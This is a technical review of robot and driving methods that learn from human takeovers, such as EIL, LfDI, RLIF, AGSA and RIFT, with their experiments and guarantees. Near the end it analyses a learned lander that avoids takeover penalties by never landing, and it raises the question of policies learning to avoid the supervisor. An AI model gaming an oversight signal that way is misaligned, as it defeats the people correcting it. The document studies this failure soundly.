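Taking over a robot hand is harder than taking over a steering wheel because the operator's fingers may be in a different position from the robot's. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is open, a system that copies the operator's pose will open the robot's hand at the moment of takeover. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gesture jump. In the paper's tests, direct switching often made the robot drop a tool or release the drill's trigger.

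Their solution is to copy how the operator's fingers move after the takeover instead of where they are. The robot tries to make the vector from its wrist to each fingertip change by the same amount as the operator's has since the takeover. If the operator's hand stays still, the robot's grip therefore doesn't change. On a task with a bread clip, this reduced the average jump in the hand's commanded position by 99.8%. Operators also had to retry a failed grasp after taking over only once in ten trials, compared with eight times under direct control. But they were slightly worse at pressing the drill's trigger, succeeding in eight of ten trials compared with all ten under direct control.

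Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a VLA that had already trained on 20 hours of demonstrations. One hour of correction data improved it more than one hour of new demonstrations, by 19% on average across three long tasks. Corrections made while the policy kept partial control generally worked better than full takeovers, which the researchers attribute to the data staying closer to what the policy does on its own. The experiment supports using corrections over extra demonstrations, though each policy had only ten test attempts. It does not isolate the benefit of removing the jump, because no policy was trained on corrections collected with abrupt switching.

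Imitation learning copies whatever happens after the human takes over, so it can also learn movements that aren't part of the recovery. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes how the movements that bring the robot's pose into line with the operator's can end up among the corrections. Its remedies are to return the robot to an earlier point, align the operator's pose before the takeover, and blend the policy's and operator's hand commands over two seconds.

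### When the corrections are poor

All these methods assume that the human's action is close to the best one available. Their losses cannot mark a human action as bad, and giving poor corrections extra weight increases the harm they do. In the eight-person study of simulated robot arms, most corrections made slower progress than a well-trained policy would have, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

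Small random errors in corrections do limited damage. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to their corrections, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the largest correction, average success fell from 81% to 76%. They suggest that the unchanged base policy could compensate for a bad adjustment on the following steps. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many examples, but a policy that copies an operator will learn the operator's consistent habits, such as hesitating after every takeover.

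*ROVE* reports this problem in a humanoid robot that operators controlled with their whole bodies. Even skilled operators often hesitated after taking over, pulled a hand back or needed time to adapt to the robot's pose. The researchers trained a VLA on these interventions with HG-DAgger, which copies every human action equally, for two tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. On both, the resulting policy did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often hesitated as its operators had. The researchers' own method did better with the same recorded episodes by estimating which actions led to progress and favouring those, so the episodes contained useful information that HG-DAgger had not extracted.

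Copying the recovery also makes no use of the policy's mistakes. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises DAgger-style methods for ignoring these negative examples, and trains on pairs that contain both the human's action and the policy's action that it replaced.

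## Learning from the moment of takeover and from the supervisor's silence

HG-DAgger learns nothing from the 50 steps in the drifting-car log when the policy was driving, but Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) uses those steps too. It treats the supervisor's inaction as a sign of approval, and a takeover as a sign of disapproval of the steps just before it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), and a longer 2022 paper added fuller proofs and another experiment.

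### Three labels for one log

EIL trains the policy to drive well enough that the supervisor never takes over, though not necessarily as the supervisor would drive. The method assumes that the supervisor has in mind a region G of good-enough state-action pairs and takes over as soon as the car leaves it.

Training tries to minimise

P(the policy is outside G) + λ · P(the policy's action differs from the supervisor's).

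EIL measures the probability of being outside G over the states that the policy reaches by itself, and the probability of a mismatch over the states in the recovery segments. The constant λ balances the two, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 1.

Nobody can write G down, so the algorithm infers it from the timing of takeovers, using three labels:

- **Good enough:** the policy's steps, except those shortly before a takeover.
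- **Bad:** the policy's last steps before a takeover. The first steps of the recovery can also get this label, because the car is still in trouble.
- **To be imitated:** every step of the recovery segment.

With a 15-step window, EIL would label steps 0 to 34 of the drifting-car log as good enough, steps 35 to 49 as bad, and steps 50 to 64 as actions to imitate. The drift starts at step 30, so steps 30 to 34 get the wrong label, and the policy learns that they are acceptable driving.

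### From labels to a score

The labels train a score function, f(s, a), and in each state the policy picks the action with the lowest score. The function only has to satisfy the constraints that the labels impose, which use a fixed threshold B. Unlike a value function, it does not predict future reward.

| Label | Constraint | Loss when the constraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | f(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, f(s, a) − B) |
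| Bad | f(s, a) > B | max(0, B − f(s, a)) |
| To be imitated | f(s, a_human) < f(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, f(s, a_human) − f(s, a′)) |

These are hinge losses, which are zero while a constraint holds and grow in proportion to any violation. With B = 0, a score of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss at step 20, which is labeled good enough, and adds nothing at step 40, which is labeled bad.

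A step can be both bad and worth imitating. At step 50, for example, the car might already be in such a bad position that every action scores above B, even though the human's action scores lowest.

A score function that equals B everywhere makes all three hinge losses zero, although it does not distinguish good driving from bad. The original constraints exclude this function because two of them are strict inequalities. Requiring bad steps to score above B by some margin would give it a positive loss.

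### What the guarantee covers

Every update changes how the policy drives, and so changes the data it produces next. Spencer and colleagues handle this as DAgger does, by treating training as a series of rounds. In each round, the current policy drives, and its log defines a loss for every setting of the score function. The learner then chooses the setting with the lowest total loss on all the logs so far.

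Suppose training lasts N rounds. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single setting, chosen with hindsight, and let γ_N be the regret, meaning how much higher the learner's own average loss was. The learner's average is then ε_N + γ_N. At least one of its policies must do as well as the average, so

loss of the best policy on its own runs ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

If the losses are strongly convex (curved like a bowl), the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, but more rounds do not remove ε_N. If a supervisor takes over at one point in a run but accepts the same driving there in the next run, no score function can satisfy both labels. Because of the loophole, a small loss alone also does not prove that takeovers will be rare.

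A corollary covers learners that use only the imitation loss, as HG-DAgger does. The theorem then guarantees that the policy will learn to copy recoveries well, but the policy may still enter bad states arbitrarily often. The 2022 paper illustrates this with a machine that makes at most two choices. It can first go right, which avoids the bad state, or left, which leads to the bad state, where the supervisor takes over and demonstrates another left turn. The example adds 1 to the loss for each bad state and each wrongly copied action.

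| Choice at the start | Choice in the bad state | Loss for bad states | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

The policy that goes left both times has copied the recovery perfectly, but it needs a takeover on every run. It has the same imitation loss as the two policies that go right at the start and never need help. A car trained this way could repeatedly drift to the edge of its lane and steer back well each time.

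The example is harsher than HG-DAgger's usual conditions because it omits the original demonstrations, which HG-DAgger keeps in its training set. A single demonstration that began by going right would distinguish these policies. The objection matters most where demonstrations are few or do not cover the situations where trouble starts.

### The small-car experiment

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step, the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, each planned 15 steps (about three metres) ahead. Each manoeuvre's score was a weighted sum of a few features, such as path curvature and distance to the nearest obstacle. Every method began with deliberately bad weights and one demonstration.

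The researchers labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They based this number on the car's planning horizon, since the car usually planned its way into a bad state over about that many steps. Sirius also uses 15 steps, but to allow for reaction time.

A human supervisor, told to be as consistent as possible, then trained the car to make a sharp right turn. The first two columns below show how many steps the car needed before it consistently avoided collisions. The other columns describe its driving after 24 rounds of up to 70 steps.

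| Method | Human-controlled steps | All steps | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 28% fewer human-controlled steps than EIL and half as much total driving. It also kept slightly further from obstacles. But it weaved, while EIL's steering was 38% less jerky and close to the human's. The researchers attribute this to HG-DAgger training mostly on abrupt recoveries, whereas EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the supervisor did not interrupt. The cloned policy steered most smoothly of all but never learned to avoid collisions.

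In simulation, EIL ranked first on both sample counts, in a straight hallway and in the right turn. The simulated supervisor suited EIL well because it took over whenever a score of the same form as the learner's passed a threshold, exactly as EIL assumes, and the learner could in principle have matched that score perfectly. The real-car test is a better guide to how EIL works with people, although it covers only one turn.

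In 2020 the researchers concluded from the real-car figures that learning only from recoveries can harm performance. In 2022 they described the same figures as showing a "clear performance boost" from the supervisor's silence. The figures show smoother driving but not faster learning to avoid collisions.

### Inconsistent supervisors

In the 2022 paper, Spencer and colleagues added a racing game with a trained neural network as the supervisor. The network often gave very different scores to nearly identical states, so some bad states were labeled good enough and some good ones were labeled bad. EIL and HG-DAgger learned from fewer samples than DAgger at first, but their performance then plateaued.

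The researchers suggest that a novice human supervisor might have the same effect. They had no consistent supervisor in the same game for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the ceiling came from inconsistency. Still, the theorem predicts a similar effect, because contradictory labels raise ε_N and extra rounds reduce only the regret.

Supervisors can also be inconsistent about when they stay silent. In the shape-sorting experiment described earlier, people withheld necessary corrections from a robot that performed badly. EIL would have labelled many of those uncorrected mistakes as good enough.

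### Moving the correction back in time

EIL also depends on the length of its window, and the right length varies between takeovers. The people in the *Q-OIL* study tended to take over when progress stalled, and a stall can last any length of time.

One alternative is to estimate what the supervisor would have done if they had reacted sooner. *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a takeover at step t responds to what the car did k* steps earlier, where k* is an unknown reaction delay. Its "backtracking" procedure goes back M steps and replaces the policy's actions with a gradual transition to the supervisor's.

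Suppose M is 15, the policy was steering 2° toward the edge at step 35, and the supervisor steered 10° away from it at step 50. A straight-line transition would give 6° away from the edge at step 45. Backtracking thus supplies a replacement for the original action at that step, which EIL would only mark as bad. But backtracking assumes that the action M steps back was a good one. In this log the car was already drifting at step 35, so M would have to be at least 21.

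Bi and colleagues also split the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts where the car should be k steps later, and the lower level picks an action to get it there. A late correction starts differently from a prompt one, but both should soon bring the car to the same place. Learning the destination is therefore less sensitive to delay than learning the steering angle. If the destination is too far ahead, however, the lower level struggles to reach it. Of the values tested, k = 5 (1.25 seconds ahead) worked best.

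In a driving simulator, backtracking and the two-level policy each helped, and the car went longest between takeovers when the researchers combined them. However, an automatic controller did much of the expert steering, so the experiment is weaker evidence about human delays. The researchers also demonstrated backtracking, without the two-level policy, on a small real truck driving among pedestrians.

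Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried a similar correction with ordinary drivers, using a driver-assistance system that controls only a car's speed. They considered such drivers too inconsistent for interactive imitation learning, since a driver may intervene reliably in one bend but not in another like it. Their system instead learns a separate speed for each point on a known route.

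Drivers tend to react late and to overreact. When a driver presses a pedal, the algorithm therefore extends the intervention backwards by half its length, up to three seconds, and then averages the driver's speed with the speed the system had planned. At a constant speed, a recovery from step 50 to step 64 would start at step 43 instead.

In a driving simulator, 43 people drove the original system and then the adaptive one. The share of time in which they pressed a pedal to override the system fell from 22.3% to 12.0%. The share fell from 54.7% to 23.0% when changes to the set speed were also counted. Because everyone drove the original system first, familiarity with the route may account for part of the drop. The system also learned from accidental interventions, and undoing that learning irritated drivers.

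Another option is not to judge the steps before a takeover. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) deals with robots that learn from whether a whole task succeeded. When a human has taken over during the task, crediting every step for a success would reward the mistakes that made the takeover necessary, and blaming every step for a failure would penalise the human's corrections. The method therefore applies the outcome only to the policy's steps after the human has handed back control. In the drifting-car log, steps 0 to 49 would get neither credit nor blame. This avoids mislabelling the drift, but it gives up anything that could be learned about those steps from the timing of the takeover.

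### Comparing stretches of driving

Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the method Zhu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, does not need to decide which steps before a takeover were bad. It builds on their running-total gate, in which α is the supervisor's tolerance for accumulated cost. After a takeover, the supervisor rates how late it was:

1. The car had made a minor mistake.
2. The car had made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
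3. The run was about to end unless someone acted immediately.
4. The car had already crashed, or the supervisor could no longer save the run.

The algorithm uses these ratings in place of α to compare stretches of equal length. If a supervisor with a tolerance of 3 took over, the cost of the stretch before the takeover must have been more than 3. If a supervisor with a tolerance of 2 did not intervene during another stretch, its cost was at most 2, so it was better. But if a supervisor took over at a tolerance of 1 and stayed silent at a tolerance of 3, the first stretch had a cost above 1 and the second a cost of at most 3. Either could have been worse, so the algorithm does not use that pair.

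From the usable pairs, LfDI learns a cost for each state and action. If C_i and C_j are the total learned costs of two stretches, the model gives the probability that stretch i was worse as

e^(C_i) / (e^(C_i) + e^(C_j)).

Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the comparisons.

In the drifting-car log, steps 20 to 49 should have a higher total cost than steps 0 to 29, provided the supervisor's tolerance was the same throughout. One comparison can't show which of the later steps had high costs. Over many logs, though, good driving appears both in stretches that ended in takeovers and in stretches that didn't, while drifting appears mainly in those that did, so the algorithm can learn a high cost for all 20 steps of the drift, including steps 30 to 34.

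LfDI adds a second source of training data by taking the human's actions and adding random noise, ε. It trains the cost of each altered action to equal the size of the noise:

(c(s, a_human + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

Finally, it trains the policy to choose low-cost actions in every recorded state and to imitate the human in states where the human had control.

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors in three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of runs that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

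| Task | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Roundabout | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Intersection | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

On the highway, LfDI's car also travelled nearly twice as far as HG-DAgger's, at a slightly lower speed. The highway task had the most training data, more than 2,200 takeovers. At the intersection, however, LfDI completed the turn about as often as HG-DAgger.

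The highway result depended heavily on the noisy human actions. Without them, 99% of runs ended early, even with several cost functions averaged together. With the noisy actions but no comparisons, 84% did. The comparisons helped only when combined with a direct indication of what a bad action looks like.

LfDI also had information that HG-DAgger did not use. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with the tolerance levels they had asked the supervisors to aim for, the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. It rose from 0.34 to 0.50 when they left out extra runs without a supervisor, in which the algorithm automatically rated every crash as 4. Both rates are still well below HG-DAgger's 0.85.

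EIL's failure on the highway task should be interpreted with caution because Zhu and colleagues had to adapt the method. Labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, apparently because those steps mixed safe and unsafe driving. In the version they reported, only steps outside that window counted as good. They attribute EIL's crashes to the assumption that silence means approval. Supervisors who reacted late had let a lot of dangerous driving pass, so EIL's costs were too optimistic. On the other two tasks, however, slightly fewer runs ended early with EIL than with HG-DAgger, so even when supervisors react late, learning from their silence is not always worse than ignoring it.

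Delay also harms HG-DAgger. In the humanoid test described earlier, longer delays lowered its reward and raised the paper's measure of early terminations from 2.14 to 6.69. With the long-delay data, LfDI reached a reward of 3,863, about 16% more than HG-DAgger, while EIL reached only 2,433. The highway result is more convincing because it used human supervisors, whereas the simulated supervisor in the humanoid test took over according to the same running total that LfDI assumes.

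### Modelling the decision to take over

MILE, from Korkmaz and Bıyık, uses the probability of a takeover instead of labels. Its gate, introduced earlier, predicts a takeover when the human's action is sufficiently better than the one they expect from the robot. MILE trains a policy together with a second network that represents those expectations, often called the human's mental model of the robot.

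The gate compares values, but MILE does not have to learn a value function. It assumes that the human chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so better actions are more likely. It follows that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s),

where π is the human's policy. MILE puts the policy it is training in place of π, so the same network determines both how the robot should act and when a takeover is likely. With continuous actions, the training loss is

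½ · (error in predicting whether the human took over) + ½ · (−ln π(a_human | s)).

When the human takes over, the policy learns to prefer the human's action. When the human does nothing, the policy learns that the robot's expected action can't have been much worse than the alternatives. The effort of taking over, c, determines how much worse it could have been. In a simulated lunar-landing task, c was 3, so a takeover had a 50% chance when the policy gave the human's action about 20 times the probability of the robot's expected action (e³ ≈ 20).

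This approach treats the supervisor's silence as weaker approval than EIL does, but it has no separate label for the steps just before a takeover. In the drifting-car log, it counts all 20 steps of the drift (30 to 49) as mildly approved because the supervisor had not yet taken over.

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE in four simulated tasks, with 15 runs of data for each. It had or tied for the best success rate on all four. However, the simulated humans took over according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage over methods that make other assumptions. The methods also received no expert demonstrations. When the researchers supplied some on a drawer-opening task, the other imitation methods became competitive.

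A test with a real robot arm and a human supervisor avoids the first problem. The arm had to push an eight-sided block through a closely fitting hole, and a policy cloned from 120 demonstrations failed at this. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE succeeded in 80% of attempts, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius improved little, if at all. This is good evidence that MILE can learn from very few takeovers, at least on one precise task.

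Later data on people's timing suggest that the gate is too simple. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm placing blocks in holes. One model predicted the moment of correction from seven features of the robot's motion, such as its direction and smoothness. A second model used only the motion's efficiency, following the common assumption that people become more likely to intervene as behaviour gets worse. The seven-feature model was more accurate.

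The researchers also concluded that people respond to the preceding motion and not just to the current state. That is plausible, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of the preceding motion, because both models could use it.

They then tested whether timing helped identify the hole a person had in mind. Timing helped when the model received only the point where the person grasped the arm and the direction in which they started to push, but not if the data included corrections from the very end of the robot's motion. When the model also received the point where the person let go, timing added nothing, because people usually released the arm close to the intended hole.

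## Using takeovers as a penalty to be avoided

EIL and LfDI both learn from the steps before a takeover, but EIL needs a fixed window of steps to label as bad, and LfDI needs the supervisor to rate how late the takeover was. Reinforcement learning can avoid both requirements by treating the takeover itself as a penalty. Over many runs, a value function learns which earlier actions made takeovers more likely. This approach also doesn't assume that the human's corrections were good.

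### Early versions on roads and sidewalks

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a real two-seat electric car this way. The car had one camera, and its policy set the steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the run ended when the safety driver took control. Before discounting, the total reward was therefore the distance the car covered without help.

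The policy started with random settings and learned to follow a 250-metre private road in 11 runs, or about 15 minutes. A car that drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers on the same road. But the researchers tested the policy only on the road where it had trained, and they reported the best result for each version of the method.

Some takeovers had nothing to do with the policy's driving, for example when another driver wanted to use the road. The safety driver could then cancel the run and restore the earlier policy. Without this option, the algorithm would have treated the interruption as a driving mistake.

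Kendall and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses of their reward. A car that maximises distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, where the turn crosses oncoming traffic. Takeovers also become rarer as the policy improves, so it has less to learn from.

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used takeovers to train a small wheeled robot to follow sidewalks. A person walked nearby with a remote control and took over when the robot hit something or entered a street or driveway. A neural network learned to predict takeovers from the camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. The robot chose the plan with the lowest sum of predicted takeover probabilities, carried out its first command, and then planned again.

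In the training data, every step after a takeover also counted as a takeover, so earlier takeovers added more to the total penalty. In an eight-step plan, a takeover that was certain to happen at the third step would add 6, while one at the eighth would add 1.

The robot trained on 17.4 km of driving with 1,926 takeovers, or about one every nine metres. On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, it averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers. A cloned policy averaged 13.4 metres, and a re-implementation of the method from *Learning to Drive in a Day* averaged 2.0. Both alternatives were at a disadvantage against LaND. The cloned policy copied the robot's own imperfect controllers, which had collected the data, instead of a human expert. The other method normally learns by trying out actions, but here it had only a fixed set of recordings.

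Kahn and colleagues reasoned that a robot that learns to avoid takeovers will also do its task, so the algorithm does not need to know the task. This was a fair assumption for their robot, because the planner controlled only its heading and could not avoid takeovers by stopping. In the car experiment, the reward for speed gave the policy a reason to keep moving. RLIF, the best-known method of this kind, neither prevents the policy from stopping nor rewards it for moving.

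### How RLIF spreads the penalty

RLIF, from Luo and colleagues, works as follows.

1. The training data start with a small set of demonstrations, in which every step has a reward of 0.
2. The current policy runs, and the supervisor takes over when it seems to be doing badly.
3. Every step goes into the training data, whoever was in control. The last step before each takeover gets a reward of −1, and all other steps get 0.
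4. An off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on all the data, and the process repeats from step 2.

In the drifting-car log, the supervisor takes over at step 50, so step 49 gets −1 and the other 64 steps get 0. The critic then moves its estimate for each step toward

r_t + γ · Q(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})),

which is the step's own reward plus the discounted value of what the policy would do next. Step 48 therefore acquires a value of −0.99, and further updates carry the penalty back through the log. At step 30, where the drift began, the value is −0.99¹⁹, or about −0.83. RLIF used a discount factor of 0.99. With the factor of 0.9 from the 2018 car experiment, the value at step 30 would be only −0.14.

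The penalty thus reaches the start of the drift without anyone choosing a window, but it also reaches the good driving before it. Step 0 gets a value of −0.61 even though nothing was wrong yet. The critic can only correct this with data from other runs. Good driving in the middle of the lane often continues without a takeover, so its average value rises toward 0, while drifting still leads to penalties. A discount factor of 0.9 would give step 0 a value of only −0.006, but it would also make it harder to learn that the early drift was a mistake.

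These figures apply only if the policy keeps acting as it did in the log. For example, once the policy learns to steer back at step 45, the drift at step 30 no longer leads to a takeover, so the drift's value rises.

RLIF's critic can learn from steps 50 to 64 that steering away from the edge leads to states where takeovers are rare, and the policy may then choose similar actions. Because RLIF does not copy this recovery segment, the policy can find a better way back if the human steered clumsily.

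### Supervisors who judge better than they act

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated supervisors of different skill on three tasks: rotating a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. In one condition, supervisors took over according to the value gap described earlier, and in another they did so at random. Pen scores are success rates in per cent, and in the other tasks a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

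| Task | Supervisor's skill | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | About 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | About 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | About 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | About 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walking | About 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | About 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 |
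| Hopping | About 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |

HG-DAgger copies the supervisor's actions, so its results got much worse as the supervisor's skill fell. With value-based takeovers, RLIF's results hardly changed on the walking and hopping tasks.

However, even the least skilled of RLIF's value-based supervisors were good judges of actions. In the walking task, for example, the value function that decided when to take over came from a 110% expert's data. HG-DAgger's supervisor lacked this advantage, because it took over when its own action differed enough from the policy's. Giving the weakest walking supervisor worse value functions lowered RLIF's score from 103 to 67 and then to 34. A person who can't tell good actions from bad would therefore teach RLIF much less.

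The timing of takeovers isn't the only source of RLIF's success. Random takeovers contain no information about the task, yet RLIF scored 75 or more on hopping with them, compared with 65 for a policy cloned from the initial demonstrations. One likely reason is that the policy's own steps carry penalties and the demonstrations don't, so the critic learns to give higher values to states that resemble the demonstrations. On the pen task, however, RLIF with random takeovers did worse than cloning, which scored 54.

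Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator, starting each task from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, using only camera images. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 test attempts. In a second task, it learned to hook a cloth and pull it open, succeeding in 95% of attempts after seven rounds. Takeovers are useful for this task because a reward formula for unfolding cloth would be difficult to write. But attempts lasted at most five seconds, and tests with real supervisors in 2026, covered later, gave weaker results.

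### What RLIF's guarantee assumes

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one. The limit compares the values of four policies, all measured from the start of a run: the best possible policy (V*), RLIF's policy (V_RLIF), the supervisor's own policy (V_exp), and the reference policy by which the supervisor judges (V_ref). It states that

V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ).

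As before, δ is the gap in value that the supervisor tolerates. The error rate ε is how often the learned policy's action differs from the supervisor's or from the reference policy's, whichever rate is higher.

The corresponding bound for DAgger has V* − V_exp in place of the minimum. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a lower upper bound only means a better guarantee and doesn't prove that RLIF performs better in any particular case.

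The theorem assumes that the learner finds the best policy for the takeover penalty, and that supervisors respond correctly to a value gap more often than not. Its most restrictive assumption is that supervisors who watched their own policy being carried out would interrupt it only through random error.

This assumption fits badly with a supervisor who judges well but drives poorly. In the proof, V_RLIF is within δε/(1 − γ) of both V_ref and V_exp, so those two can differ by at most twice that amount. RLIF's advantage over DAgger in the guarantee has the same limit. If the supervisor drives far worse than they judge, either the assumption fails or the last term is large.

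With γ = 0.99, that term is 100δε. Two steering angles almost never match exactly, so for a car ε will be close to 1 and the term close to 100δ. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound is useful only when δ is well below 1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why RLIF did so well with the least skilled simulated supervisors.

### A trained gate

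RLIF still needs a person to watch constantly and take over at the right moments. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) introduces AGSA, which trains a second policy, called the gating agent, to decide when the person takes over. AGSA is based on the idea that people can judge a takeover more reliably afterwards than they can time one in the moment.

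At each step, the gating agent either leaves the policy in control or asks the human to drive, whichever has the higher learned value. If it asks for help, the human drives for four steps, then judges whether the takeover was needed and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. The first judgement counts directly toward the gating agent's reward. The second trains a reward model from pairs of stretches, much as LfDI learns its costs, and the model's output also counts toward the gating agent's reward.

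The driving policy gets a reward of −1 on the step before each takeover and 0 on its other steps, as in RLIF. But it never trains on the human's steps, so it can't learn bad habits directly from a clumsy recovery.

Xue and colleagues compared the methods in a driving simulator with students who had little or no experience with it. Each method trained for 20,000 steps.

| Measure | RLIF | AGSA |
|---|---|---|
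| Steps that needed human involvement | 20,000 | 7,900 |
| Safety cost during training | 63 | 51 |
| Success rate on new roads | 19% | 40% |
| Safety cost per test run | 3.9 | 5.8 |

The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road. AGSA's policy had a higher cost per test run but also earned more reward, and the ratio of cost to reward was about the same for both methods. Participants reported that AGSA required much less concentration than RLIF and was less stressful.

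The test included random control delays and sudden speed-ups to imitate remote operation, which make it harder for a person to take over on time. This favoured AGSA, which does not rely on people to do so. Each method also had only three training runs.

In simulation, with programs as supervisors, AGSA and RLIF did nearly equally well on a hopping task, but when the task was to make a two-legged cheetah run, AGSA scored 87 and RLIF 16. Xue and colleagues attribute RLIF's poor result to an inaccurate value function, which triggered takeovers at the wrong times. This fits the earlier finding that RLIF depends on good judgement.

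AGSA also has a performance guarantee, but it is only useful when the reward model is very accurate. The trained policy can be worse than the human by at most 4ε_r/(1 − γ)², where ε_r is the reward model's largest error in any state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound rules out no policy unless ε_r is below 0.0025.

### Many ways to avoid a takeover

Better timing doesn't change what the policy learns to do. In both RLIF and AGSA, the policy is penalized for takeovers but gets no reward for completing the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, argue that this leaves the task underspecified unless takeovers are very informative.

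Suppose a car chooses at every step between waiting, driving on and swerving, and is always in the same situation afterwards. A policy is then completely described by the share of steps on which it makes each choice, and the three shares add up to 100%. All the possible policies form a triangle, whose corners are the policies that always make the same choice.

If the supervisor takes over only when the car swerves, any policy that only waits or drives on, in whatever mix, never needs a takeover. This includes a policy that never moves the car, and the penalty gives the algorithm no reason to prefer one that drives.

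The same reasoning applies to larger problems. Let d(s, a) be the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and let φ(s, a) be the probability that this leads to a takeover. The takeover rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a).

If the learner can represent every possible policy, the achievable sets of shares form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The takeover rate is linear on this shape, so the policies with the lowest rate occupy one whole face, which may be a single corner, an edge or something larger. Training to avoid takeovers can bring the policy to this face, but it doesn't determine which point on the face is best.

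Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the takeovers are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. If driving on earns 1 and waiting earns 0, this difference is 1 in the example. If the supervisor also took over whenever the car waited, the face would shrink to the corner where the car always drives on, and the difference would be 0. (An action can also lie off the face without triggering a takeover itself, if it makes a later one unavoidable.)

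The supervisor's strictness helps to explain RLIF's good results. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the supervisor usually took over when the policy's action was worth less than 97% of the supervisor's own, so few useless policies could avoid takeovers. The operator of the real arm took over whenever the policy seemed to be doing badly, so an arm that merely hovered could not avoid them either. A safety driver who intervenes only to prevent crashes gives the policy much less information about where to go.

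Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated lunar lander. Their simulated supervisor stopped the run only if the craft was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by never approaching the ground, so the craft did not land. Separate training runs also produced quite different policies, as one would expect if many policies could avoid the penalty.

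This failure can occur even if the policy does not deceive or resist the supervisor. A later section discusses whether training can teach a policy to avoid the supervisor instead of the danger.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues prove that, whenever takeover-free policies include at least two different patterns of behaviour, any fixed choice among them will be worse than another for some reward. The algorithm therefore needs further information about the task to choose well.

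Their method, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), gets this information from a prior policy, π₀, such as one cloned from demonstrations. It trains a new policy to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ (−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)))].

The first term penalises takeovers. The KL term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the prior's, and ω sets the strength of the KL penalty. In most of the lunar-lander tests, ω was 0.001.

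In the three-action example, the best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to π₀(a) · e^(−φ(a)/ω). When ω is very small, the policy almost never swerves and chooses between the other two actions in the same ratio as the prior. RLIF's learning algorithm instead favours varied behaviour when the penalties are equal, so in theory it would wait half the time.

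| Policy | Waits | Drives on | Swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| RLIF, in theory | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| RIFT, with very small ω | 22% | 78% | 0% |

RIFT removes behaviour that leads to takeovers while preserving the task knowledge in the prior. It does not eliminate the waiting, because neither the takeovers nor the prior shows that waiting is wrong.

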